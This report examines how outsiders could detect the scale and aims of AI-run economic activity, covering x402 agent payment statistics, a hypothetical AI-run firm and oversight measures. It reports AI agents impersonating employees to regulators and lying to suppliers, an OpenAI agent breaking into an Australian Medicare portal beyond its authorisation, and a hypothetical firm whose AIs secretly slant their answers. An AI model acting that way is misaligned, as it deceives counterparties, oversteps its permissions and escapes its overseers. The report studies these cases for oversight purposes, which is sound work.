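Artemis looks for such payments with rules that it keeps partly secret so that projects can't evade them. According to Bankless, Artemis classed 47% of all payments up to December 2025 as artificial. Four Pillars' *x402 on Polygon* reports an average share of 64% between 9 November and 7 February, and 90% on the worst day. Four Pillars later reported that the share had fallen to between 20% and 30%.

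Ling and colleagues instead traced where the money came from before each payment and where it went afterward. If one address had funded hundreds of wallets with identical amounts, and those wallets then paid a single recipient, they treated the whole group as linked. In one case, a funder gave 337 wallets $40 or $50 each. The wallets made 31.6 million payments to one recipient, which sent 98% of the money back to the funder.

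A payment counted as fictitious only if a wallet had paid itself or if money never left a group of linked wallets. Other payments within a group counted as internal.

| Type of payment on Base | Share of payments | Share of value |
|---|---|---|
| Fictitious | 21% | 54% |
| Internal to linked wallets | 64% | 17% |
| Other | 15% | 29% |

Internal payments are the main source of disagreement. Bankless repeats Artemis's praise for x402secure and LucyOS as services with millions of small payments and almost no artificial activity. Ling and colleagues put both in a linked group that made 29.5 million payments, only 0.9% of which reached anyone outside the group. Both descriptions could be accurate, because a company that manages wallets for its customers' agents might fund them all from one account, and those customers could still be real. The ledger can't show whether they are, but it shows that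 analysts shouldn't count the payments as millions of sales between independent firms.

The amount of genuine trade therefore remains very uncertain. At most $20.3 million of the $44.1 million could not be shown to be fictitious, and that includes the internal payments. Only $187,861 went from apparently unrelated buyers to services listed in Coinbase's public catalogue. Some of the rest may have gone to real sellers outside the catalogue.

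Headline figures for AI agent payments could easily have misled investors. *The honest number behind AI agent payments*, an article by Levine, a partner at the investment firm a16z crypto, reports that one month's volume was said to be $24 million, but the ledger showed only $3 million, and removing artificial trades left $1.6 million.

#### Telling agents from scripts

*Who's Actually Paying?* (Hodge, 2026), written for the cryptocurrency-tracing firm TRM Labs, examined $52.7 million of x402 payments on three blockchains. Removing self-payments, bulk flows from one or two payers, and sellers with fewer than ten buyers left $25.6 million. Even a genuine payment may not involve AI, because an ordinary script can follow the same steps as an AI agent.

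He then looked for payers that might be agents. A loose test accepted payers whose payments averaged less than a dollar and varied in size. A strict test also required them to have paid this way for months, and to have either joined a public register of agents or paid more than one seller. Payers that passed accounted for between 0.6% and 7.5% of the remaining value, or roughly $150,000 to $1.9 million. Hodge acknowledges that an agent that repeatedly buys the same service at a fixed price would look like a script and fail both tests.

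Payment timing has a similar weakness. Ling and colleagues found that payers of publicly listed services were much more active at some hours than others, while the linked groups paid at nearly the same rate day and night. Where customers are usually people, a steady rate might suggest artificial activity, but a real organization run by AI could also buy at all hours.

### x402 in late 2026

By the summer of 2026, payments were again numerous but very small. Jin, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Web4 Agent Economy*, counted 11.64 million payments on Base over 30 days, using data collected on 3 August. The payments were worth $639,049 in total, an average of 5.5 cents each. The daily number of payments was more than twice the average for the first half of the year. Sellers outnumbered buyers by 84,314 to 16,892, which is unusual for a market, though one owner can hold many addresses on either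 side.

Bitquery recorded 9.7 million signed USDC transfers on Base in August. That total includes transfers unrelated to x402, so the number of x402 payments had probably fallen since July. The Defiant's *Visa's Sheffield Pegs Adjusted x402 Volume at $19M* reports that Visa and Artemis estimated total x402 spending across all blockchains at $19 million after removing artificial activity, up from $15.0 million in April. About 4,000 wallets accounted for 90% of that spending.

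*AI agents are on a shopping spree* (Grigera Naón, 2026) reported in October that the analysis firm Chainalysis had counted more than 138 million payments on Base. Ling and colleagues had already counted 136.7 million by June, and Jin's team counted nearly 12 million more in the following weeks. Chainalysis must therefore have used a narrower definition, because the other two counts add up to at least 148 million. Analysts can publish inconsistent figures even when they read the same public ledger.

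### The cost of faking each record

Making Bitcoin's hash rate look 1% higher requires actually computing 1% more hashes. In November 2026, that would have taken about 103 megawatts, even with machines using 10 joules per trillion hashes, and the electricity would have cost about $124,000 a day at Cambridge's price. The miner would have earned bitcoins in return.

The owner of the 337 wallets, by contrast, produced 23% of all x402 payments on Base over nine months, while $6,917 of its money left the group. Facilitators paid the network fees, which Ling and colleagues estimate at $355,583 for all 136.7 million payments, or about a quarter of a cent each. The number of payments is therefore weak evidence of trade unless each payment costs the payer something it can't recover.

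Neither ledger identifies the owners of its addresses. Mining pools usually sign the blocks they find, but a pool may represent thousands of miners. Some x402 sellers publish their addresses on their websites, and agents can join a public register, which held 386,665 identities when Jin and colleagues examined it. Hodge points out that registration is voluntary, most participants don't register, and nobody verifies the claims of ownership.

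The records also contain little information about why someone mines or pays. A listed company and a government trying to avoid sanctions could mine bitcoins with the same machines and produce identical blocks. A one-cent x402 payment could buy a weather forecast or a stolen password, or it could buy nothing.

AI computing leaves no public record comparable to either ledger. Bitcoin miners must publish a solution to get paid, and anyone can calculate how much work a solution takes on average. An AI company can train a model or answer a customer's request without publishing anything, so outsiders must estimate its computing from signs such as cooling equipment in satellite images. Since 2024, Core Scientific, a US mining company, has been converting some of its sites to hold CoreWeave's AI computers. When it turns off a site's mining machines, the world's hash rate falls, but the ledger doesn't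 show that the site still uses electricity or that it now runs another company's computers.

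## What outsiders could see of an AI-run firm that rents its computers

Outsiders can examine the land and buildings of a mining company that converts its sites to AI computing, but a firm that rents computers there may have neither. AI systems run the hypothetical firm described here, which has no staff or premises. It rents 1,000 Nvidia H100 chips from a cloud provider and sells a research service to ten businesses. In law it would belong to a person or another company, because an AI system has no legal personality.

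### Its size in megawatts and dollars

An H100 draws up to 700 watts. Epoch AI's factor of 1.74 for the equipment around non-Nvidia chips gives a first estimate of the firm's IT power:

1,000 × 700 watts × 1.74 = 1.22 megawatts

For Nvidia's chips, Epoch AI takes the power of the whole server from data sheets. Nvidia rates a server with eight H100s at 10.2 kilowatts, or 1,275 watts per chip. Epoch AI adds 14% for equipment outside the servers, which brings the firm's total to 1.45 megawatts. That is about 1.5% of the 100 megawatts below which Epoch AI misses many sites, and the chips would fill only part of someone else's building. A 1% error in the estimated capacity of Colossus 1 would be nearly three times the firm's computing power.

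The rent depends on the price per chip-hour, and a thousand chips running all year use 8.76 million chip-hours. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* tracks one-year contracts for H100s. Narahari's *H100 Rental Price in September 2026* (2026), written for Akash, which sells on-demand rentals, cites a median price for chips rented that way. IntuitionLabs' *H100 Rental Prices Compared* (2025, since updated) gives Amazon's price for capacity that customers reserve and pay for in advance.

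| Type of rental | Price per chip-hour | Yearly rent for 1,000 chips |
|---|---|---|
| One-year contract, October 2025 | $1.70 | $14.9 million |
| One-year contract, March 2026 | $2.35 | $20.6 million |
| Median on-demand price, November 2026 | $3.39 | $29.7 million |
| Amazon's prepaid capacity, October 2026 | $5.97 | $52.3 million |

The firm would spend about $30 million a year on rented computers, so it would reach the 10% disclosure threshold only if its cloud provider had revenue of $300 million or less. That spending would have been 1.6% of CoreWeave's revenue in 2024. Anthropic's contract with SpaceX was 500 times as large, even at the June price.

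Suppose each of the ten customers pays $4 million a year. The sum of their squared revenue shares is 0.1, so a panel with 1% of all possible customers would have a typical error of 315%. To reduce the error to 5%, the panel would need 98% of the firm's customers, which in practice means all ten. If each customer paid monthly, the firm would receive 120 payments a year, among billions of other B2B bank transfers.

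### Shops that AI systems have run

The closest real examples are small shops, which are much easier to observe. In 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs, an AI safety company, had a Claude model nicknamed Claudius run a shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. Anthropic's *Project Vend* describes the first trial, which lasted about a month. The model lost money, partly because employees persuaded it to sell tungsten cubes far below cost.

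The follow-up, Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), reports better results from newer models, a customer database and a procedure for checking costs before quoting a price. Loss-making weeks largely disappeared, and the business expanded to New York and London. Anthropic also added an AI chief executive, which cut discounts by about 80% but approved requests for leniency towards customers about eight times as often as it refused them. The shop may have made money despite the chief executive.

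People still did a lot of the work. They stocked the shelves and delivered the goods, and they approved purchases because Claudius had no access to a payment system. An employee stopped it from agreeing to buy onions in January at a price fixed in advance, which a 1958 US law forbids. The organisers also had to step in after Claudius announced that a member of staff had been elected chief executive.

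Andon Labs then opened businesses to the public. The company gave an AI agent called Luna $100,000, a three-year lease and the goal of making a profit, according to KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco*. Another agent, Mona, runs a café in Stockholm. The Express Tribune (2026) reports that Mona requested permits and advertised jobs on Indeed and LinkedIn, and Daily Sabah adds that it arranged the electricity and internet contracts. The café's website names its operating company, Vectorview AB, according to The Northern Voices' *When Your Boss Is a Bot*. An outsider could read the job advertisements and the website, but the utilities and the city held the contract and permit records.

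Fortune (2026) reports that Andon Labs formally employs the San Francisco staff, although co-founder Lukas Petersson describes these businesses as having no human decision-makers. *AI Boss Fires Human Worker For First Time At San Francisco Store* (Pandey, 2026) reports that people reviewed Luna's recommendation to dismiss a worker who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts, then carried it out.

The café's sales also reveal little about why it operates. PYMNTS reports in *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* that the café took in 44,000 kronor, about $4,700, in its first two weeks. By November it was making fewer than ten sales on most days, and Mona's computing often cost at least as much as the café took in, according to *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can’t turn a profit* (Tuutti, 2026). Someone with perfect sales records would see a failing café and might expect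 it to close. Andon Labs runs it to learn how AI manages a business, which outsiders know because the company told them.

Some of the AI's misconduct reached counterparties directly. PYMNTS reports that Mona impersonated two employees in emails to city regulators. The regulators had the emails, but a message under an employee's name would look ordinary. In an earlier vending-machine simulation, Daily Sabah reports, an AI agent promised refunds it never paid and lied to suppliers about competitors' prices. A real customer would probably notice a missing refund, but a supplier could seldom check what a competitor had offered.

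### Sorting the traces

Suppose the hypothetical firm at first gives customers the most accurate answers it can. Later, the AI systems running it begin to slant the answers in favour of one company whose products the customers are considering. The firm still uses the same chips and sends the same invoices. The table shows which records would reflect the firm's size and which would change with its aims.

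| Trace | Who can read it | Reflects the firm's size | Changes if only the aims change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company registration | Anyone | Barely | No |
| Web domain and website | Anyone | Barely | Only if the firm describes itself differently |
| Customers' published accounts | Anyone, in some countries | Barely | No |
| Ownership records | Anyone or only officials, depending on the country | No | Only if the owners change too |
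| Tax returns | Tax authority | Yes | No |
| Bank payments | The firm's bank and the banks of those it deals with | Yes | Only if money goes to or comes from someone new |
| Cloud provider's logs | Cloud provider | Yes | Possibly, if the pattern of use changes |
| Answers that customers received | Each customer | Partly | Yes |
| Complaints | Recipient, and the public if a court or regulator publishes them | No | Yes, once someone notices the harm |
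| Job advertisements, payroll, office lease | Nobody, because they do not exist | – | – |

#### Traces anyone can read

Company registers show that a firm exists, but many show little else. In Delaware, where many US companies are registered, the founding document of a limited liability company gives its name and the agent who receives its legal papers. The document need not name the owners or managers. The UK register also lists directors, major owners, a code for the line of business and annual accounts.

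Even the UK accounts might not show this firm's sales, because small companies may leave the profit and loss account out of their public filing. A UK company generally counts as small if it meets two of three conditions: turnover of no more than £15 million, assets of no more than £7.5 million and no more than 50 employees. A firm with no employees that rents its computers could meet the last two however much it sold. The rules are based on the assumption that a business with large sales will usually need staff or assets.

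Registration records would show when someone registered the firm's web domain, but registrars now hide most owners' names. Public logs of website security certificates can reveal the address of a new service before a firm announces it. They would not show a shift towards slanted answers on the existing service. Each customer's accounts would include the $4 million it paid, but only within a larger total for operating costs, and would rarely name the supplier.

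#### Records that counterparties hold

The cloud provider would know who opened the account, how many chips the firm used and when they were busy. It could see how much data left the servers and where it went, though providers don't normally read what their customers compute. The logs would look the same if the firm's AI gave slanted answers, because these take about as much computing as accurate ones. The logs would change if, for example, the firm used its chips to contact thousands of unfamiliar computers. If the firm bought access to a commercial AI model instead of running its own copy, the model's developer might also have the text of the firm's requests.

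Banks have to check who their business customers are and report suspicious transactions to the authorities, but those reports are confidential. A bank would also have little reason to report a firm with ten steady customers and a regular cloud bill. If the firm were paid on a public ledger, anyone could see the amounts but not what the payments were for.

Only the customers would have records that depended directly on the firm's aims. They could compare its answers with one another or with what happened later. But each customer would see only a tenth of the business, and a slight slant in the answers might look like ordinary error until several customers compared their records. Businesses also tend to complain to the supplier first, and many contracts require private arbitration of disputes, so years could pass before the public learned of a problem.

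The fullest record would be inside the firm, in its AI systems' instructions, working notes and messages. If the firm kept these logs, they might show when and how its aims had changed. Outsiders would see them only if the firm disclosed them or a court or regulator obtained them.

#### Records that would not exist

An ordinary firm with $40 million of sales leaves many traces through its staff. Its job advertisements describe the skills it needs for its next project. Its employees post their work histories online, talk to reporters and sometimes leak documents. Outsiders learned more about what Wirecard was doing from the leaked client list that helped to expose it than from years of its published accounts. The hypothetical firm would have no employee who could leak such a list.

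The absence of staff might attract attention, since few firms with sales of that size have no employees. But an analyst who searched a register for large firms without staff would find mostly holding companies and investment funds, which commonly have no employees of their own.

### How the Medicare breach came to light

In June 2026, an AI agent broke into an Australian government website while doing ordinary research. OpenAI was training and testing an internal model that lacked some of the safeguards of its public products, and asked it how much the government spent per person on medicines for skin conditions in communities in Victoria. *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (Gibson, 2026) quotes OpenAI's explanation that the model had trouble finding the answer and then took actions the company had not authorised. The model got into the non-public part of a portal for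 statistics on Medicare, the public health insurance scheme.

Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs most of the timeline from emails and text messages released to parliament in November. Jha (2026), in *What does the OpenAI Medicare hack reveal about Australia's cyber security?*, gives the date Australia's cyber security agency was alerted.

| Date in 2026 | Days since the breach | Event |
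|---|---|---|
| 19 June | 0 | The agent enters the portal |
| By 12 August | 54 | OpenAI's security team records the incident |
| 10 September | 83 | OpenAI emails an address for tip-offs from the public |
| 11 September | 84 | Services Australia, which runs the portal, sees the email |
| 15 September | 88 | Services Australia confirms the weakness, and the cyber security agency is alerted |
| 19 September | 92 | The prime minister's office learns of the breach |
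| 23 September | 96 | The prime minister announces it in New York |

OpenAI noticed the breach first, and only because another incident in July, involving the AI company Hugging Face, led it to review billions of past training and evaluation runs. Services Australia, whose computers the agent had entered, learned of the breach from OpenAI's email and then depended on OpenAI for much of the detail. OpenAI's account changed. In the email, OpenAI said there was no evidence that the model had accessed credentials (passwords and similar keys). *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), OpenAI's later apology, published on 28 September, lists credentials among the items the model retrieved, according to Gibson's quotations from it. In both accounts, OpenAI said that the model had not accessed patients' records.

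The agent broke into the health portal to get a statistic of the kind that governments publish, but anyone who saw only the break-in would probably have guessed that it was trying to steal medical records. Its developer had not changed the goal of the task, so even a reliable signal of that goal would not have warned of the breach.

#### Public records of the agents' activity

Outsiders did find traces of similar activity in public records. Cable, Chiu and colleagues (2026), in *Early rogue AI agent activity and attempts to hack found on urlquery.net*, searched the published results of a service that scans web addresses for security threats. They found tens of thousands of requests that appeared to come from AI agents, going back to at least 6 March. Most were attempts to look up data. Three sets included attempts to hack the data source, which in one case was the Australian Institute of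 Health and Welfare, a government statistics agency. Those attempts took place on 20–21 June, after the Medicare breach, so they were not a record of it.

The requests showed what the agents were looking for. One of the earliest, for example, was for Thai statistics on drug enforcement. Few of the outside signals in the earlier cases revealed this much about purpose, but the requests did not identify the agents' operator. Cable and colleagues linked two of the three hacking attempts to OpenAI because the targets, tactics and timing matched activity that the company had already acknowledged.

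The records had been accumulating for more than six months when Cable and colleagues published their findings on 23 September, the day of the prime minister's announcement. Once people knew what to look for, others quickly found more. The forensics company Asymmetric Security began investigating after the news from Australia, and by 1 October it had traced OpenAI's agents to 55 websites, including those of the FBI and the Mayo Clinic (Smalley, 2026, *OpenAI software attempted to secretly scrape data from dozens of prominent websites*). *AI Agents Targeted U.S. and Canadian Government Websites* (Cable, Chiu and colleagues, 2026) added evidence from a Portuguese web archive, including evidence of failed attempts to hack the US Department of Education and Canada's national library.

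### Identity checks on cloud customers

Governments could require cloud providers to collect more information about their customers. In January 2024, the US Commerce Department proposed that American providers verify the identities of foreign customers and their owners. Providers would also have to report foreign customers that trained large AI models capable of aiding cyberattacks. The department had not issued a final rule by the end of 2025. Cloud companies objected to the cost and warned that foreign customers would move to providers in other countries. The proposal also raises privacy concerns, because providers would have to hold identity documents for many customers who had done nothing suspicious.

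If the hypothetical firm were American, the proposed rule would require its provider to establish little more than the firm's nationality. A broader US order from 2023, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, required companies to report any computing cluster capable of 10²⁰ operations a second, wherever its owner came from. By Epoch AI's measure of chip performance, 1,000 H100s would have reached only 2% of that threshold.

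An identity check would give the same result before and after the firm began to slant its answers. SpaceX knew that Anthropic was its tenant at Colossus 1, but could not tell from that alone what Anthropic was computing. The check would be more useful after a complaint, when investigators could ask the provider whose account had caused the harm.

### Identifiers for AI agents

Another proposal would give each AI agent an identifier that the people and programs it deals with can check. Researchers led by Alan Chan suggested in 2024 that the identifier could also link to information such as the system's developer and any past incidents. Cloudflare has promoted a narrower version for websites, in which an agent's operator signs each request with a secret key and the website checks the signature against a published key. OpenAI adopted this method for its public ChatGPT agent in 2025, and the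 body that sets many of the internet's technical standards began work on a common version the same year.

These systems are voluntary, like the public register that some paying agents join, so they mainly identify operators that want websites to recognise them. Websites could refuse unsigned requests from programs, but this would block many harmless requests, and the companies that check signatures would gain power over who can use the web.

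An identifier might have shortened the Australian case. If the agent's requests had carried OpenAI's signature, Services Australia could have contacted the company in June. But someone at the agency would have had to notice the intrusion first, and nothing in the emails released to parliament suggests that anyone did.

Identifiers would help customers and websites connect separate incidents to the hypothetical firm. One customer's report of a doubtful answer is weak evidence, but ten reports about the same identifier could reveal a pattern. Such reports would still depend on people noticing something wrong.

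### Ownership registers

Ownership registers record the people who own or control a company, directly or through other companies. The United Kingdom has published one since 2016, covering anyone with more than 25% of a company's shares or votes. In November 2025 it began requiring directors and major owners to verify their identities, addressing a long-standing complaint that people could enter false names.

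The European Union moved away from full public access after its highest court ruled in 2022 that opening the registers to everyone interfered too much with owners' privacy. A 2024 directive gives access to people with a legitimate interest, such as journalists investigating money laundering. Member states had until July 2026 to put those rules into national law.

The United States narrowed its register much further. The Corporate Transparency Act of 2021 required most small companies to report their owners to the Treasury, which expected the law to cover about 32 million companies. Banks and law enforcement agencies could have used the information, but the public could not. Business groups challenged the law in court as an invasion of privacy and a burden on small firms. In March 2025, the Treasury exempted all companies formed in the United States, so the requirement now applies only to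 foreign companies registered to do business in the country. A federal appeals court upheld the law that December, but its ruling did not restore the requirement for domestic companies.

An American version of the hypothetical firm would therefore not have to report its owners to the Treasury. A British version would have to register its owners, but an AI system cannot be listed as one. The entry would name a person or company that might have no part in the firm's daily decisions. Regulators would know whom to hold responsible, as they do with Andon Labs' café, but the entry would not change if the AI systems began to pursue something their owner had not intended.
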